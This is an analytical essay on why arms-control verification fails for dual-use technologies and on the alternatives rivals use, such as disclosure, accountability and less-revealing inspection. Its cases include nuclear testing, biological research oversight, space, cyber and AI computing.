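# Cooperative transparency between rivals when arms-control verification does not work

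## How verification works and why it fails for some technologies

Arms control is agreement between states to limit weapons they might otherwise use on each other. Such states have little reason to trust one another, so their agreements usually include some means of verification. Verification means collecting evidence to judge whether a party is keeping an agreement, without relying on that party's word.

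Verification works well for some weapons and badly for others, in large part because some rely on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Inspectors may need extensive access to a dual-use plant to learn what it is for, and its owner may have reasons other than cheating to refuse.

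Rivals who cannot verify each other's compliance can use weaker arrangements. One is cooperative transparency, in which parties agree to disclose information about their activities, short of proof that they comply. A common form is the confidence-building measure, an agreed step meant to reduce suspicion, such as advance notice of a military exercise or a yearly declaration (a state's own written account of its facilities or activities). A second arrangement is accountability, a duty to explain doubtful activities to others, with consequences if the explanation is inadequate.

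A state that owns a laboratory handling dangerous pathogens might list it in a yearly declaration, as members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, have agreed to do. It might also tell a rival what the laboratory works on and why. If the rival can ask about a suspicious equipment purchase, and the state faces consequences for a poor answer, then the state is accountable. These measures amount to verification only if the rival, or a body it trusts, can gather its own evidence and reach its own judgement.

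### What a classical regime does

The usual model for verification is the treaties by which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. The parties define what they are limiting and declare how many they have and where. Each side checks the other's declaration against its own satellites and other intelligence sources, which diplomats call national technical means. Where satellites cannot settle a question, inspectors go to agreed sites. Officials then judge from incomplete evidence whether the other side is complying. If they find a breach, their government has to respond by protesting, suspending its own obligations or building up its own forces.

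Few agreements have used every step. The SALT agreements of the 1970s did not provide for inspectors, but later treaties did, from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to New START, which lapsed in February 2026.

A missile silo is easy to verify because it is fixed in place and has no civilian use. Rockets were harder at first. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), trace the change through declassified American intelligence estimates. By 1962 American analysts had located the main Soviet space-launch facilities, but they could not distinguish the space programme from the missile force because both used the same boosters and launch sites. So when the two governments discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the United States asked to inspect both civilian and military sites, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles were in silos, while space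 launchers had grown larger and flew from well-known sites with extensive support buildings. Analysts could now tell the two apart, and American negotiators stopped asking for inspections.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the same change to better satellites. Jane Vaynman, a political scientist, co-wrote both papers, and the two accounts explain the change better together than either does alone. American satellites had found the Soviet launch sites by 1962, yet the freeze still failed, which favours the explanation based on the rockets themselves. But the Americans still had to count the silos, which they could hardly have done without satellites.

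Judging compliance and responding to violations get less attention than sensors do, and sceptics of arms control criticise these steps most strongly. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations and keeps honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped, to protect the negotiating process. If so, detection is much less useful, even with better satellites, because a state that expects no response to cheating has little to fear from being caught.

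### Distinguishability and integration

Warships, missiles and spacecraft all have civilian counterparts. States have managed to limit warships and missiles, but talks on anti-satellite weapons have repeatedly failed. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe attribute this difference to two properties of the technologies.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. It depends on the technology's size and appearance, how much of their development the military and civilian versions share, how and where states deploy them, and how fast an owner could convert one into the other. Integration is how deeply a technology reaches into the civilian economy and the armed forces. It tends to be high when a technology does many different jobs and each additional unit is cheap.

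Monitors have to inspect more when distinguishability is low, and their inspections can do more harm when integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of a deal to limit armed drones. Inspectors would need to visit civilian drone factories to check that none were building armed drones. During these visits, they would also learn how large a drone force the country could produce in wartime, which factories to bomb, and perhaps how a commercial firm designs its power systems.

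The two properties combine in four ways. Silo-based missiles are easy to tell apart from civilian technology and have few uses, so limits on them are fairly easy to negotiate. Military and civilian nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, but the technology has few uses and is confined to a few isolated sites. States have therefore let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect civil nuclear plants. West German officials in 1967 worried about industrial espionage but raised no fear for their other military secrets. Battleships are easy to recognise, but they are part of a shipbuilding industry full of other secrets. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited them without inspections, and each navy relied on its own intelligence. Vaynman and Volpe expect negotiations to fail for the last combination, technology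 that is hard to tell apart and present everywhere, which they call the dead zone.

To test this, they listed every technology that states have armed themselves with in the modern era and that is a weapon or weapon platform in its own right. The list has twenty-four technologies, divided into twenty-nine episodes because some changed character over time. For each episode they graded both properties, then searched agreements, failed negotiations and government records for signs that worries about detection or disclosure had shaped the result. By their grading, twenty-three episodes strongly support the theory, one moderately supports it and five are neutral. The moderate case is modern biotechnology, which is covered by a treaty that has no verification system.

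No episode counts against the theory, but that result calls for some caution. Vaynman and Volpe both devised the categories and graded the cases. Only five episodes fall in the dead zone, including motor vehicles, where the lack of any agreement counts as strong support. The lack of any agreement on hypersonic vehicles counts as neutral because they judged that other factors made a deal unattractive. They claim only that technology matters when other things are equal.

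Their history of spacecraft is more persuasive than the tally, because it shows one technology moving from the best position for arms control to the worst. In the 1960s scientific satellites looked and behaved differently from anything that might carry a bomb, and American officials thought it would be extremely difficult to hide a weapon in orbit. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, therefore has no verification provisions. Space stations and craft that could manoeuvre and dock arrived in the 1970s, and a craft able to dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Meanwhile, satellites came to be used for navigation, targeting, shipping and surveying. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the American Space Shuttle to count as one. The Americans refused, but could not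 find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless.

Bad relations alone cannot explain why the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on satellites, because they reached agreements on missiles during the same periods. In June 1979 they signed the SALT II agreement on missiles while their satellite talks were making no progress. In the late 1980s they worked out elaborate inspections for missiles but again failed to agree on satellites. The Reagan administration had told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban because so many spacecraft had some capacity to attack satellites, and that inspections close enough to help would disclose too much.

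The table sets out where five technologies stand on the two scales.

| Technology | Can an outsider tell military from civilian use? | How widely do armies and industry use it? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, since 1970 | Yes, by their silos, launchers and bases | For few tasks | Several agreements, some with inspections |
| Biotechnology, since 1953 | Hardly; the agents are microscopic and the equipment is shared | Narrowly in armies, very widely in industry | A ban without verification |
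| Spacecraft, since 1970 | Hardly; a repair craft can also attack | Widely in both | Talks, no agreement on anti-satellite weapons |
| Cyber tools | Hardly | Widely in both | Proposals, no agreement |
| AI data centres | The building yes, the work inside it no | Widely in both | Not part of the test |

Vaynman and Volpe did not grade AI, but they predicted that it would fall in the dead zone. Any sign of military purpose would be hidden in source code, and states would be reluctant to show that code for fear of what else it might reveal. This prediction goes beyond their data, because they excluded technologies that only enable or improve other weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology.

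Daley, writing three years later, places AI computing somewhere between the silo and the fermenter. The largest training runs, the long computations that produce new models, need thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity, cooling, and a supply chain with few suppliers. Much of this is visible to satellites. But the same cluster of chips may serve university research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed size, a monitor might want the chip inventory, the way the chips connect, the network traffic and details of the workload. A rival could also use that information to learn how quickly the country could mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks lay. Satellites can therefore help monitors find a large data centre, as they can a silo, but verifying what happens inside it is difficult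 for the same reasons as inspecting a fermenter.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest avoiding this problem by limiting what states do with a technology rather than what they own. Observers would then need to see only the effects of an action. They concede that the response can come only after the damage.

### Access that reassures also exposes

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals seldom agree to limit arms because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. That information can help the inspectors' own government in a war or an arms race, and the inspected state knows it. Coe and Vaynman think the fear of secret cheating explains too little, since a state that wants to prove its good faith can let the other side in, and inspectors cost almost nothing compared with the $2.7 trillion that the world spent on its militaries in 2016.

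They work this out in a model with two states. One may arm in secret. The other watches and can respond with force or with weapons of its own. In each period, an attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. The watcher detects an attempt with probability *τ*, which rises if the arming state opens itself to monitoring. In simplified notation, the temptation to cheat in secret is under control when

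δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the state's incentive to cheat. *G* is what the state would gain from having new weapons, compared with what it would get under punishment. This gain counts only if the attempt succeeds, and the cost of the attempt is subtracted. The left side is what the state would forfeit by cheating. *S* is the surplus that a deal creates by sparing both sides the expense of arming and conflict. The state loses this surplus if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if the attempt fails and the watcher catches it. The factor *δ* discounts the future.

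Monitoring raises *τ*, and with it the left side. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, rivals could always strike a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. But a deal also requires that openness not improve the watcher's prospects in a conflict so much that it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. No deal is possible when the minimum access needed for transparency exceeds the maximum that security allows.

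An invented example shows how this happens. It simplifies the model by treating exposure simply as a loss to the host. This loss is the security cost of access, the harm a state suffers because inspection or disclosure also reveals things a rival can exploit. Suppose a state gains 6 from undetected cheating and loses 4 if caught. If inspectors catch cheating with probability *p*, the state can expect 6(1 − *p*) − 4*p* from cheating, which falls to zero at *p* = 0.6. Detection must therefore reach 60% to deter cheating. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 5 to the state before subtracting the security cost of access.

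| Level of access | Chance of detection | Expected gain from cheating | Security cost | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 50% | +1 | 4 | +1 |
| High | 90% | −3 | 9 | −4 |
| High, with better shielding | 90% | −3 | 4 | +1 |

The host could accept medium access, but cheating would still be worthwhile. High access deters cheating, but the host would refuse it because it would lose more from exposure than it gains from the agreement. With only these two options, neither works. High access would work if better shielding reduced the host's loss from 9 to 4. The shielding must hide the host's other secrets without hiding violations, because high access would no longer deter cheating if detection fell below 60%.

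Deterrence depends on the penalty as much as on the inspectors. If the penalty for being caught were 9 instead of 4, a 40% chance of detection would deter cheating, and medium access would be enough. If the cheat expected only a mild protest, worth 1, the chance of detection would have to reach about 86%. This is why the National Institute for Public Policy's complaint about unanswered violations matters. A government known for ignoring violations has to demand more intrusive access to get the same deterrence.

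Between the world wars, Britain had no illegal weapons to hide, but it resisted inspection of its land and air forces because inspectors would have found how little was there. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". British ministers wanted to hide this weakness from France as much as from an enemy. They had promised to defend France against Germany, and they feared that the French would stop believing the promise once they saw the stocks.

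Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the most damaging case. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, note that nearly all the obstruction happened at places tied to Saddam Hussein's personal safety, above all his palaces and the Special Security Office, which both concealed weapons work and guarded his life. The United States was meanwhile trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the latest inspection request would endanger the regime. High-level American officials took the refusals as proof of hidden weapons, and the 2003 invasion followed. Coe and Vaynman also argue that if inspections had not endangered Saddam, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse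 them and there would have been no war, but this is much harder to establish than the pattern of obstruction.

The INF Treaty shows how inspections can be designed to protect secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory, and negotiators settled for less. One of the measures American experts devised was a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders also changed their minds about inspection, having come to think that their generals opposed it mainly to cover up waste and incompetence. The security risk that governments see in granting access is therefore partly their own estimate, which can be wrong.

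These cases make the trade-off between transparency and security hard to dismiss, but they do not show how often it decides the outcome of talks. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of those races and is little help in estimating how many talks failed because of the trade-off. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, starts with why adversaries do or do not negotiate in the first place. Daley likewise allows that a government that expects a lasting advantage from being ahead in AI has little use for mutual warning, however discreet the monitoring.

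### How much doubt is acceptable

The invented example has a clear threshold of 60%, but real governments never know the figures needed to calculate one. Even good monitoring leaves residual uncertainty, the doubt about compliance that remains after all the agreed evidence is in, and someone has to decide how much of it to accept. The failed negotiations over a ban on all nuclear tests, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union held between 1958 and 1963, show how that decision is made.

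Seismographs could record underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so Western governments wanted the right to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomatic history, the Soviet government held that equipment outside a country's borders was enough. The two sides still negotiated over inspections. According to a chronology in Time, the Americans suggested 20 a year in 1960 and the Soviets countered with three, but withdrew that offer in 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

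American officials at first maintained that science should determine the number of inspections a year. An Eisenhower-era paper in the online archive of ICAAD rejects any quota resting on "a purely political decision". Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, later told Nikita Khrushchev that the American negotiator had spoken of eight to ten inspections a year, down from between twelve and twenty. Khrushchev replied that he thought inspection unnecessary and offered two or three only for the sake of agreement. At talks that January, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*, the American side called two or three unacceptable and wanted a number that all parties would have confidence in. By February the United States was asking for seven.

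Better seismology accounts for some of that fall, but not for the last gap, between seven and three. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), William Foster, the head of the American arms-control agency, expects 40 or 50 unidentified tremors a year in the Soviet Union and thinks other information might rule out as many as half, which would leave 20 to 25. Seven inspections would have covered about a third of them, and three about one in seven or eight. Inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors, so the odds of catching a test were probably better than those fractions. But no seismologist could show that a third was enough and a seventh too little. The answer depended on how much a secret test would gain the Soviet Union, how much its leaders feared discovery, and how much risk the American Senate would tolerate.

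Wiesner, the president's science adviser, observed in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)* that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote regions with few military secrets. He proposed keeping Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and adding two for the Kuriles alone. He estimated that this would deter secret tests about as well as five inspections anywhere in the country, with little extra exposure of military secrets. He also admitted that he did not know whether the Soviets wanted a ban at all.

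In July 1963 Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, and the three governments signed one. The number of inspections had been one obstacle to a full ban, but a 1973 entry in the Congressional Record mentions other unresolved issues about inspection. Underground testing then became routine, as the National Security Archive points out, so refusing to accept the remaining doubt allowed the arms race to continue.

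Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, adds that opponents of an agreement can exploit real uncertainty. A state could in principle muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a very large underground cavity. Critics of a test ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig such a cavity unnoticed. Both sides made technical claims, but the science did not settle which standard to apply. Daley expects the same dispute over how large a secret AI training run a monitor must be able to detect, how reliably and how quickly.

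People who accept that verification will sometimes fail disagree about what rivals should do when it does. Some want rivals to disclose and explain what they are doing, and to accept the remaining doubt. Others want engineers to develop verification methods that reveal less information beyond what inspectors need. A more radical proposal is to make AI research almost completely open, leaving few secrets for inspections to expose. Sceptics would have states rely on their own intelligence services and on deterrence, and not depend on a rival's openness for anything important.

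## The case for disclosure and explanation in place of verification

People who favour disclosure begin with the harm that mistaken suspicion does. In the introduction to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a volume of essays for the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Paxton (2024) cites a study of the 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. Eighteen of them probably never had a programme, three only considered one, and the other 23 had one or probably did.

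Suspicion can itself lead states to start weapons programmes. Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues, in the same volume, describe how incomplete knowledge of German sabotage against animals in the First World War increased other states' interest in biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, another contributor, gives an example from the Second World War. Hitler had banned biological weapons, but Allied intelligence officers reasoned that Germany must have a programme because it had many skilled biologists. This fear helped persuade the United States to start its own.

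If governments knew more about what their rivals' laboratories were doing, they might make fewer of these mistakes. Disclosure could also hinder a state that was cheating. Once it had described its laboratories, staff and research, it would have to keep its secret work consistent with that description for as long as the programme ran. Neither benefit requires anyone to prove that a state has no weapons.

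### Advanced co-operative security

Scholars at the University of Maryland developed this view in most detail. One of them was Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification Daley used. Her *Verification and advanced co-operative security* (2002) adapted co-operative security, an idea that American scholars had first applied to armies. As they described it in the early 1990s, countries would agree on standards for the size, deployment and operations of armed forces, under which each could defend itself but not launch a large attack abroad. Governments would reassure each other by revealing a great deal about their weapons and operations.

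Gallagher argued that limits on quantities cannot work for biology as they do elsewhere, because anyone with a small sample of a virulent organism can quickly grow a large amount. To tell proper from improper work, experts need detailed information about "who is doing what, why and how". Scientists and companies hold much of that information, so they have to take part alongside governments.

Her "advanced" version has three layers. Participants first report on their own activities and document that they are following the rules. Authorities then routinely compare these reports with information from other sources. If they find a discrepancy, they can ask for more information, inspect the site and take further steps until they either resolve the doubt or find evidence of a violation.

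Gallagher calls all of this verification, because she uses the word for any process of assessing compliance. In the usual, narrower sense, only the cross-checks and inspections would count. She does abandon American officials' frequent demand that verification expose every militarily significant violation by a devious enemy in time for a response.

She assumes that most participants will want to comply because they share the system's aims. In her view, they will report more freely if they need not fear confusing rules, impossible standards, false accusations or criminal charges for honest mistakes. They must also trust the authorities with their secrets. She therefore proposes that the system's designers work out how much of the necessary information is already public, decide how much more should be, and keep the rest in databases with strict rules on access and use.

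### The Maryland scheme for pathogen research

The Maryland group applied this approach to research on dangerous pathogens in a scheme they called the Biological Research Security System. *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens* (Steinbruner, Harris and colleagues, 2007) presents a prototype, with draft questionnaires for researchers and a trial database.

They concentrated on research because it received little scrutiny. The BWC does not restrict research, and most national rules dealt with how laboratories stored, shipped or released pathogens. Yet scientists with good intentions can produce dangerous results. The standard example is a 2001 Australian experiment in which researchers engineered a mousepox virus that could overcome mice's genetic resistance to the disease.

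The scheme would be compulsory in every country and would cover university, company and government laboratories. Scientists and their laboratories would both need licences to do research of concern. Scientists would then submit each proposed project for review, at a level that depended on the organism the project started with or might produce. The relevant properties Gallagher lists are how easily the organism spreads, how many of the people exposed to it fall ill, and how many of those die.

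A local body would review work of potential concern, such as an experiment that might turn a fairly harmless microbe into a dangerous one. A national body would review work with known threats such as anthrax, which can kill many people but, unlike smallpox, does not cause a self-sustaining epidemic. An international body would review research that could put an appreciable fraction of humanity at risk, including any work with smallpox. Other biological research would need no new review.

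Reviewers would weigh the likely benefits of the work against its risks before it began, and would oversee it once it was under way. Steinbruner and colleagues want the review bodies to include scientists, security and public-health experts and representatives of the public, and to exclude anyone directly involved in the project. Gallagher adds that, for the most dangerous research, scientists would need international approval for each experiment. They would work only at approved sites under international supervision, and special rules would govern how they shared their results.

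Laboratories would report regularly on their work, and auditors would check the reports. They could look for inconsistencies within a laboratory's annual report, compare it with reports from collaborating laboratories, and compare approved proposals with later papers and patents. If a laboratory's patents described experiments that no reviewer had approved, auditors could ask it to explain them.

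When something looked wrong, the authorities would first ask about it. If the rules had been unclear, or the laboratory had lacked the money or skills to follow them, the authorities would clarify the rules or offer help. If they found evidence of a deliberate and serious violation, they would turn to adversarial investigation and enforcement, either within the system or through another national or international body. Gallagher does not say what the penalties would be.

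Military and commercial secrets make this much harder. Gallagher proposes that laboratories report fully to their own governments. The governments would keep the most sensitive details confidential but show them to the international authorities on request, under agreed rules. The less the governments were willing to show, the more the authorities would have to rely on challenge inspections, which a state must accept when others suspect it of cheating.

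For rivals, this raises the original problem again at the sites that matter most, because a government that will not admit foreign inspectors to a biodefence laboratory may not want to give foreign reviewers its files either. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft compliance protocol for the BWC because it feared the protocol would expose its business and national security secrets. The European Union and many non-aligned countries thought the draft protected such secrets well enough, according to Steinbruner and colleagues.

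Local review may also be weaker in practice than its rules suggest. American institutions already had biosafety committees to review genetic-engineering experiments, and in 2004 a campaign group, the Sunshine Project, examined how they worked. According to Steinbruner and colleagues, it found scores of biotechnology companies with no registered committee, including about three dozen doing biodefence research for the government. Many of the registered committees did not meet, or approved projects without reviewing them individually. A compulsory system would deal with the missing committees, but the others could still approve everything unless national officials supervised them closely.

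Steinbruner and colleagues admit that their global system, which remains a proposal, would restrict scientists' freedom, that it has no close international precedent, and that many people would call it impossible. They accept that societies might choose less protection, at least at first, but want that choice to be deliberate.

### Enhanced transparency

NTI asks for less and concentrates on the risk that states will develop biological weapons. In NTI's *Strengthening Trust in Bioscience Research & Development*, "enhanced transparency" means measures that go beyond the BWC's existing declarations but stop short of a full verification regime, such as the one in the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane explain that states could use many components of verification without expecting to judge compliance with high confidence.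 They doubt that even intrusive inspections could always provide that confidence. Inspectors might learn exactly which pathogens a laboratory held and still not know whether it was developing weapons.

NTI fears that suspicions about biological weapons could lead to an arms race. In 2022 Russia alleged that the United States was backing the development of biological weapons in Ukraine, which the United States and Ukraine deny. In 2024 satellite images revealed a major expansion of Sergiev Posad-6, a Russian laboratory with historical links to biological weapons.

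BWC members had meanwhile set up a working group in 2022 to discuss compliance and transparency, and NTI released a set of options at its meeting in August 2025. To prepare NTI's *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*, researchers interviewed experts and held a workshop with more than 30 participants. They recommend six actions:

- Define the kinds of weapons programme that the measures should address, and update the definition as science advances.
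- Test whether analysts using AI can find signs of dangerous or illegal work in public data.
- Run a pilot project in which visitors to laboratories collect samples and data by standard methods, while protecting intellectual property.
- Modernise the BWC's declarations.
- Create a joint assessment process, through which states can demonstrate their own compliance and assess that of others.
- Strengthen the BWC's support unit, as a step towards a permanent organisation.

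Nobody currently has the job of following up on what states declare. The joint assessment process and the stronger support unit would fill that gap. When Yassif and colleagues wrote, the support unit had three full-time staff and the BWC's annual budget was $1.5 million.

Analysts can collect public data without a state's consent. Bertherat and colleagues suggest that scientific papers might reveal a growing interest in a suspicious subject, company records might show a surge in equipment purchases, and satellite images might show new construction. Photographs on social media sometimes reveal equipment by accident, and reports of unusual disease outbreaks can provide leads. None of this is likely to prove that a weapons programme exists, and some of it will produce false alarms. Bertherat and colleagues also expect governments hostile to the West to distrust findings from Western organisations.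 Such findings might therefore alarm a rival's enemies more easily than they reassure the rival.

Site assessments need the host's consent, so Yassif and colleagues propose rewards for institutions that volunteer. These could include faster regulatory review, access to special funding and cheaper insurance. Such rewards might attract companies and universities. Military laboratories are likely to worry a rival more, but they have little use for cheaper insurance.

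The Maryland scheme would impose common duties on everyone who does dangerous research, whereas NTI offers governments a set of measures they could adopt separately, some without United Nations approval. NTI's approach is easier to start, but it also lets states choose the measures that expose them least.

### Attribution and accountability

Bertherat and colleagues conclude that transparency can reduce the pressure to race but is unlikely to prevent biological weapons programmes by itself. They recommend adding channels for states to question doubtful information and settle concerns, with as little political interference as possible. Without such channels, a hostile government could use isolated facts from a rival's disclosures for propaganda. States would also need some way to investigate allegations and enforce the ban.

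Other contributors to the volume consider how to hold states accountable for what investigators find. Attribution means establishing who was responsible for an attack or an accidental release. Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, estimates that effective attribution would reduce future biological weapons activity worldwide by 10% to 25%. He guesses that about half the incentive to pursue these weapons comes from being able to attack in secret, and that attribution could remove at most half of that part, hence the upper figure of 25%. He presents the estimate as a personal judgement, and no data directly support it.

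Attribution cannot deter a state that wants others to know about its weapons, perhaps because it hopes to use them as a cheap substitute for a nuclear deterrent. Lewis thinks better intelligence on secret programmes would help more, since it could expose such a state before it was ready to reveal itself.

Identifying a culprit achieves little if nobody responds. Amanda Moodie Muldowney, a specialist in weapons policy, asks what should happen after detection, a question the American strategist Fred Iklé posed in 1961. Governments can denounce the violator, impose sanctions, go to the United Nations Security Council or use military force. Iklé doubted the value of denunciation because he thought people around the world soon forget. A permanent member of the Security Council can veto action against itself or an ally, as Russia did repeatedly to protect Syria after chemical attacks there. Governments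 can sometimes act without the Council. Germany, France and Sweden have brought legal cases against members of the Syrian regime, and at least 27 countries expelled Russian diplomats after the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, England.

All these responses assume that someone has established a violation. They offer less guidance when a state gives a poor explanation for a suspicious laboratory and nobody can prove what happens inside, which is when a duty to explain would matter most. A state can give a poor explanation with few consequences unless governments agree beforehand how they will respond, perhaps with a site visit or the withdrawal of scientific co-operation.

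### Rules for conduct

Vaynman and Volpe suggested limiting what states do with a technology instead of what they own. Others have proposed this for cyber operations and space.

*Reimagining Cyber Arms Control*, a study by the Stimson Center, an American think tank, proposes regulating behaviour and its results. A limit on cyber weapons would require defining them, but software may be a weapon only when used in a certain way. Its owner can also copy or recreate it after supposedly destroying it. Inspectors measuring a country's arsenal could expose both its capabilities and the gaps in its defences. The study therefore recommends a set of narrow agreements on particular threats instead of one comprehensive treaty.

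It draws on two arrangements for controlling arms exports. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, a government must consider before each export how the buyer might use the weapons, and must refuse the export if it knows the weapons would be used in genocide or certain other atrocities. Members also report their arms trade each year. The Stimson Center thinks governments could develop similar criteria for exports of surveillance and hacking software.

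The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of 42 exporting countries, has a narrower form of disclosure. A member that approves a sensitive export must notify the others within 60 days if another member refused an essentially identical one in the previous three years. The sale can still go ahead, but the other members learn of a decision they might question.

The Arms Trade Treaty's record is a reason for some caution. The treaty has no enforcement mechanism of its own, fewer members have been reporting, and more of them keep their reports private. For cyber operations, rules on conduct remove the need to inspect arsenals, but someone still has to show who broke into a network. Researchers have proposed an international group of independent experts to do this using open, standard methods, though the Stimson Center notes that the idea has gained little political support.

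West and Doucet (2022), in *A Security Regime for Outer Space*, favour rules on conduct in addition to limits on hardware. They analysed 56 arms-control agreements and held workshops with arms-control and space specialists. They concluded that verification was only one of the tools needed, alongside openness about activities, channels for exchanging data and plans for handling disputes.

The superpowers' missile agreements of 1972 contain an early example of such a rule. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, including its reconnaissance satellites, but neither had to give up every device that could do so. A modern agreement might let states keep repair craft, which can also attack satellites, but require notice before one approaches another country's satellite. Other countries could track the approach, so this rule would be easier to monitor than most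 rules for cyberspace. They might still misread the purpose of the approach. West and Doucet do not expect norms of good behaviour to be enough where military rivalry is intense.

### How disclosure differs from classical verification

The table compares classical verification with disclosure and explanation. The last column mostly follows Gallagher's version, which is the most detailed.

| | Classical verification | Disclosure and explanation |
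|---|---|---|
| What must a party show? | The number and location of limited weapons, with enough access to check them | What it is doing, why, and under what safeguards |
| Who sees it? | The other side's officials, or international inspectors | Local, national or international reviewers, depending on the danger; some of it the public |
| Who must explain a doubt? | Usually the accuser has to gather evidence first | The laboratory or state whose activity raised the doubt |
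| What counts as success? | Monitors detect a significant violation in time for a response | Confidence grows by enough to justify the cost and intrusion |
| What follows a breach? | Protest, suspension of obligations or a military build-up | Clarification or help for honest mistakes; investigation and penalties for deliberate violations |

A duty to explain is useful when the evidence is ambiguous, because a worried state can ask for an explanation without proving an accusation. States can also abuse it. In November 2022 Russia took its allegations about Ukraine to the Security Council under the BWC, which Moodie Muldowney regards as a purely political use of the treaty. A government that answers such accusations in good faith may give its accuser more material to distort.

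Gallagher's standard of success is easier to meet than the classical one but harder to test. Monitors can estimate their chance of detecting a missile or an explosion. Nobody has an equally good way to measure how much a disclosure has reassured a rival, or whether the rival was right to feel reassured.

### If only the honest disclose

The main objection is that only honest states will disclose everything. A state with a secret weapons programme can describe its legitimate laboratories in detail and leave out the weapons laboratory. The George W. Bush administration made a similar argument against the BWC protocol, saying its measures could not reliably detect secret work on small amounts of deadly pathogens.

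Gallagher replies that if everyone who does legitimate work has to report it, anyone who refuses will stand out. How well this works depends on how many honest states take part. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 20 have secret programmes. If 72 of the 80 honest countries report, along with 12 cheats who submit false accounts, half of the 16 countries that don't report are cheating, so a failure to report is a strong warning. But if only 40 honest countries report, perhaps because the others lack staff or interest, 40 honest countries and 8 cheats don't report, and a failure to report is no reason for extra suspicion. The BWC is closer to the second case, since only a little over half of its members have submitted declarations in recent years.

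Cheats who do report have to be caught in other ways, which is why Gallagher wants cross-checks. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research suggests that auditors could check on specialists. She argues that a lack of expertise has held back biological weapons programmes more than a lack of equipment has. Iraq had plenty of money and bought suitable fermenters, but could not expand production until a fermentation expert joined the programme in the late 1980s. It also bought equipment for drying biological agents but never found anyone who could use it properly. Auditors who knew where a country's few specialists worked might notice if some of them disappeared from civilian research. A state could avoid this kind of detection by training specialists in secret from the start, but that would take longer and cost more.

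Gallagher also argues that no preventive system could detect every secret programme, so it is unfair to judge disclosure by that standard. Her scheme is meant to prevent accidents and careless research as well as weapons work, and a careless laboratory often has no reason to hide. This is a good answer for legitimate laboratories, but it is less reassuring to a government whose rival may already have a secret programme. Disclosure would mainly make that programme more expensive, and a wealthy state might be willing to pay the extra cost.

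## The case for building verification that reveals less

Many engineers and some political scientists want to keep checking a rival's secret programmes, and argue that verification often fails because its methods are crude. Inspectors ask to walk through a whole plant because nobody has built a way to check only whether the state is complying with the agreement. A better method would let a state prove its compliance without revealing its other secrets, which would ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

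### Managed access and information barriers

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a challenge inspection of any facility or location in another member's territory, including commercial laboratories and military bases. Its managed access rules let the host shield whatever is irrelevant to compliance. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains chemicals on the treaty's lists. It may also ask inspectors to choose some rooms at random instead of visiting them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy inspectors by other means about anything it withholds.

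Restricted analysis is the best way to separate the evidence inspectors need from the host's secrets. With an instrument that searches only for listed chemicals, inspectors can check whether a factory has made nerve agent without learning anything about the company's new pesticide. Covering a machine works less well, because inspectors can't tell whether the cover hides a trade secret or a violation, so they have to judge whether the host's other evidence is good enough.

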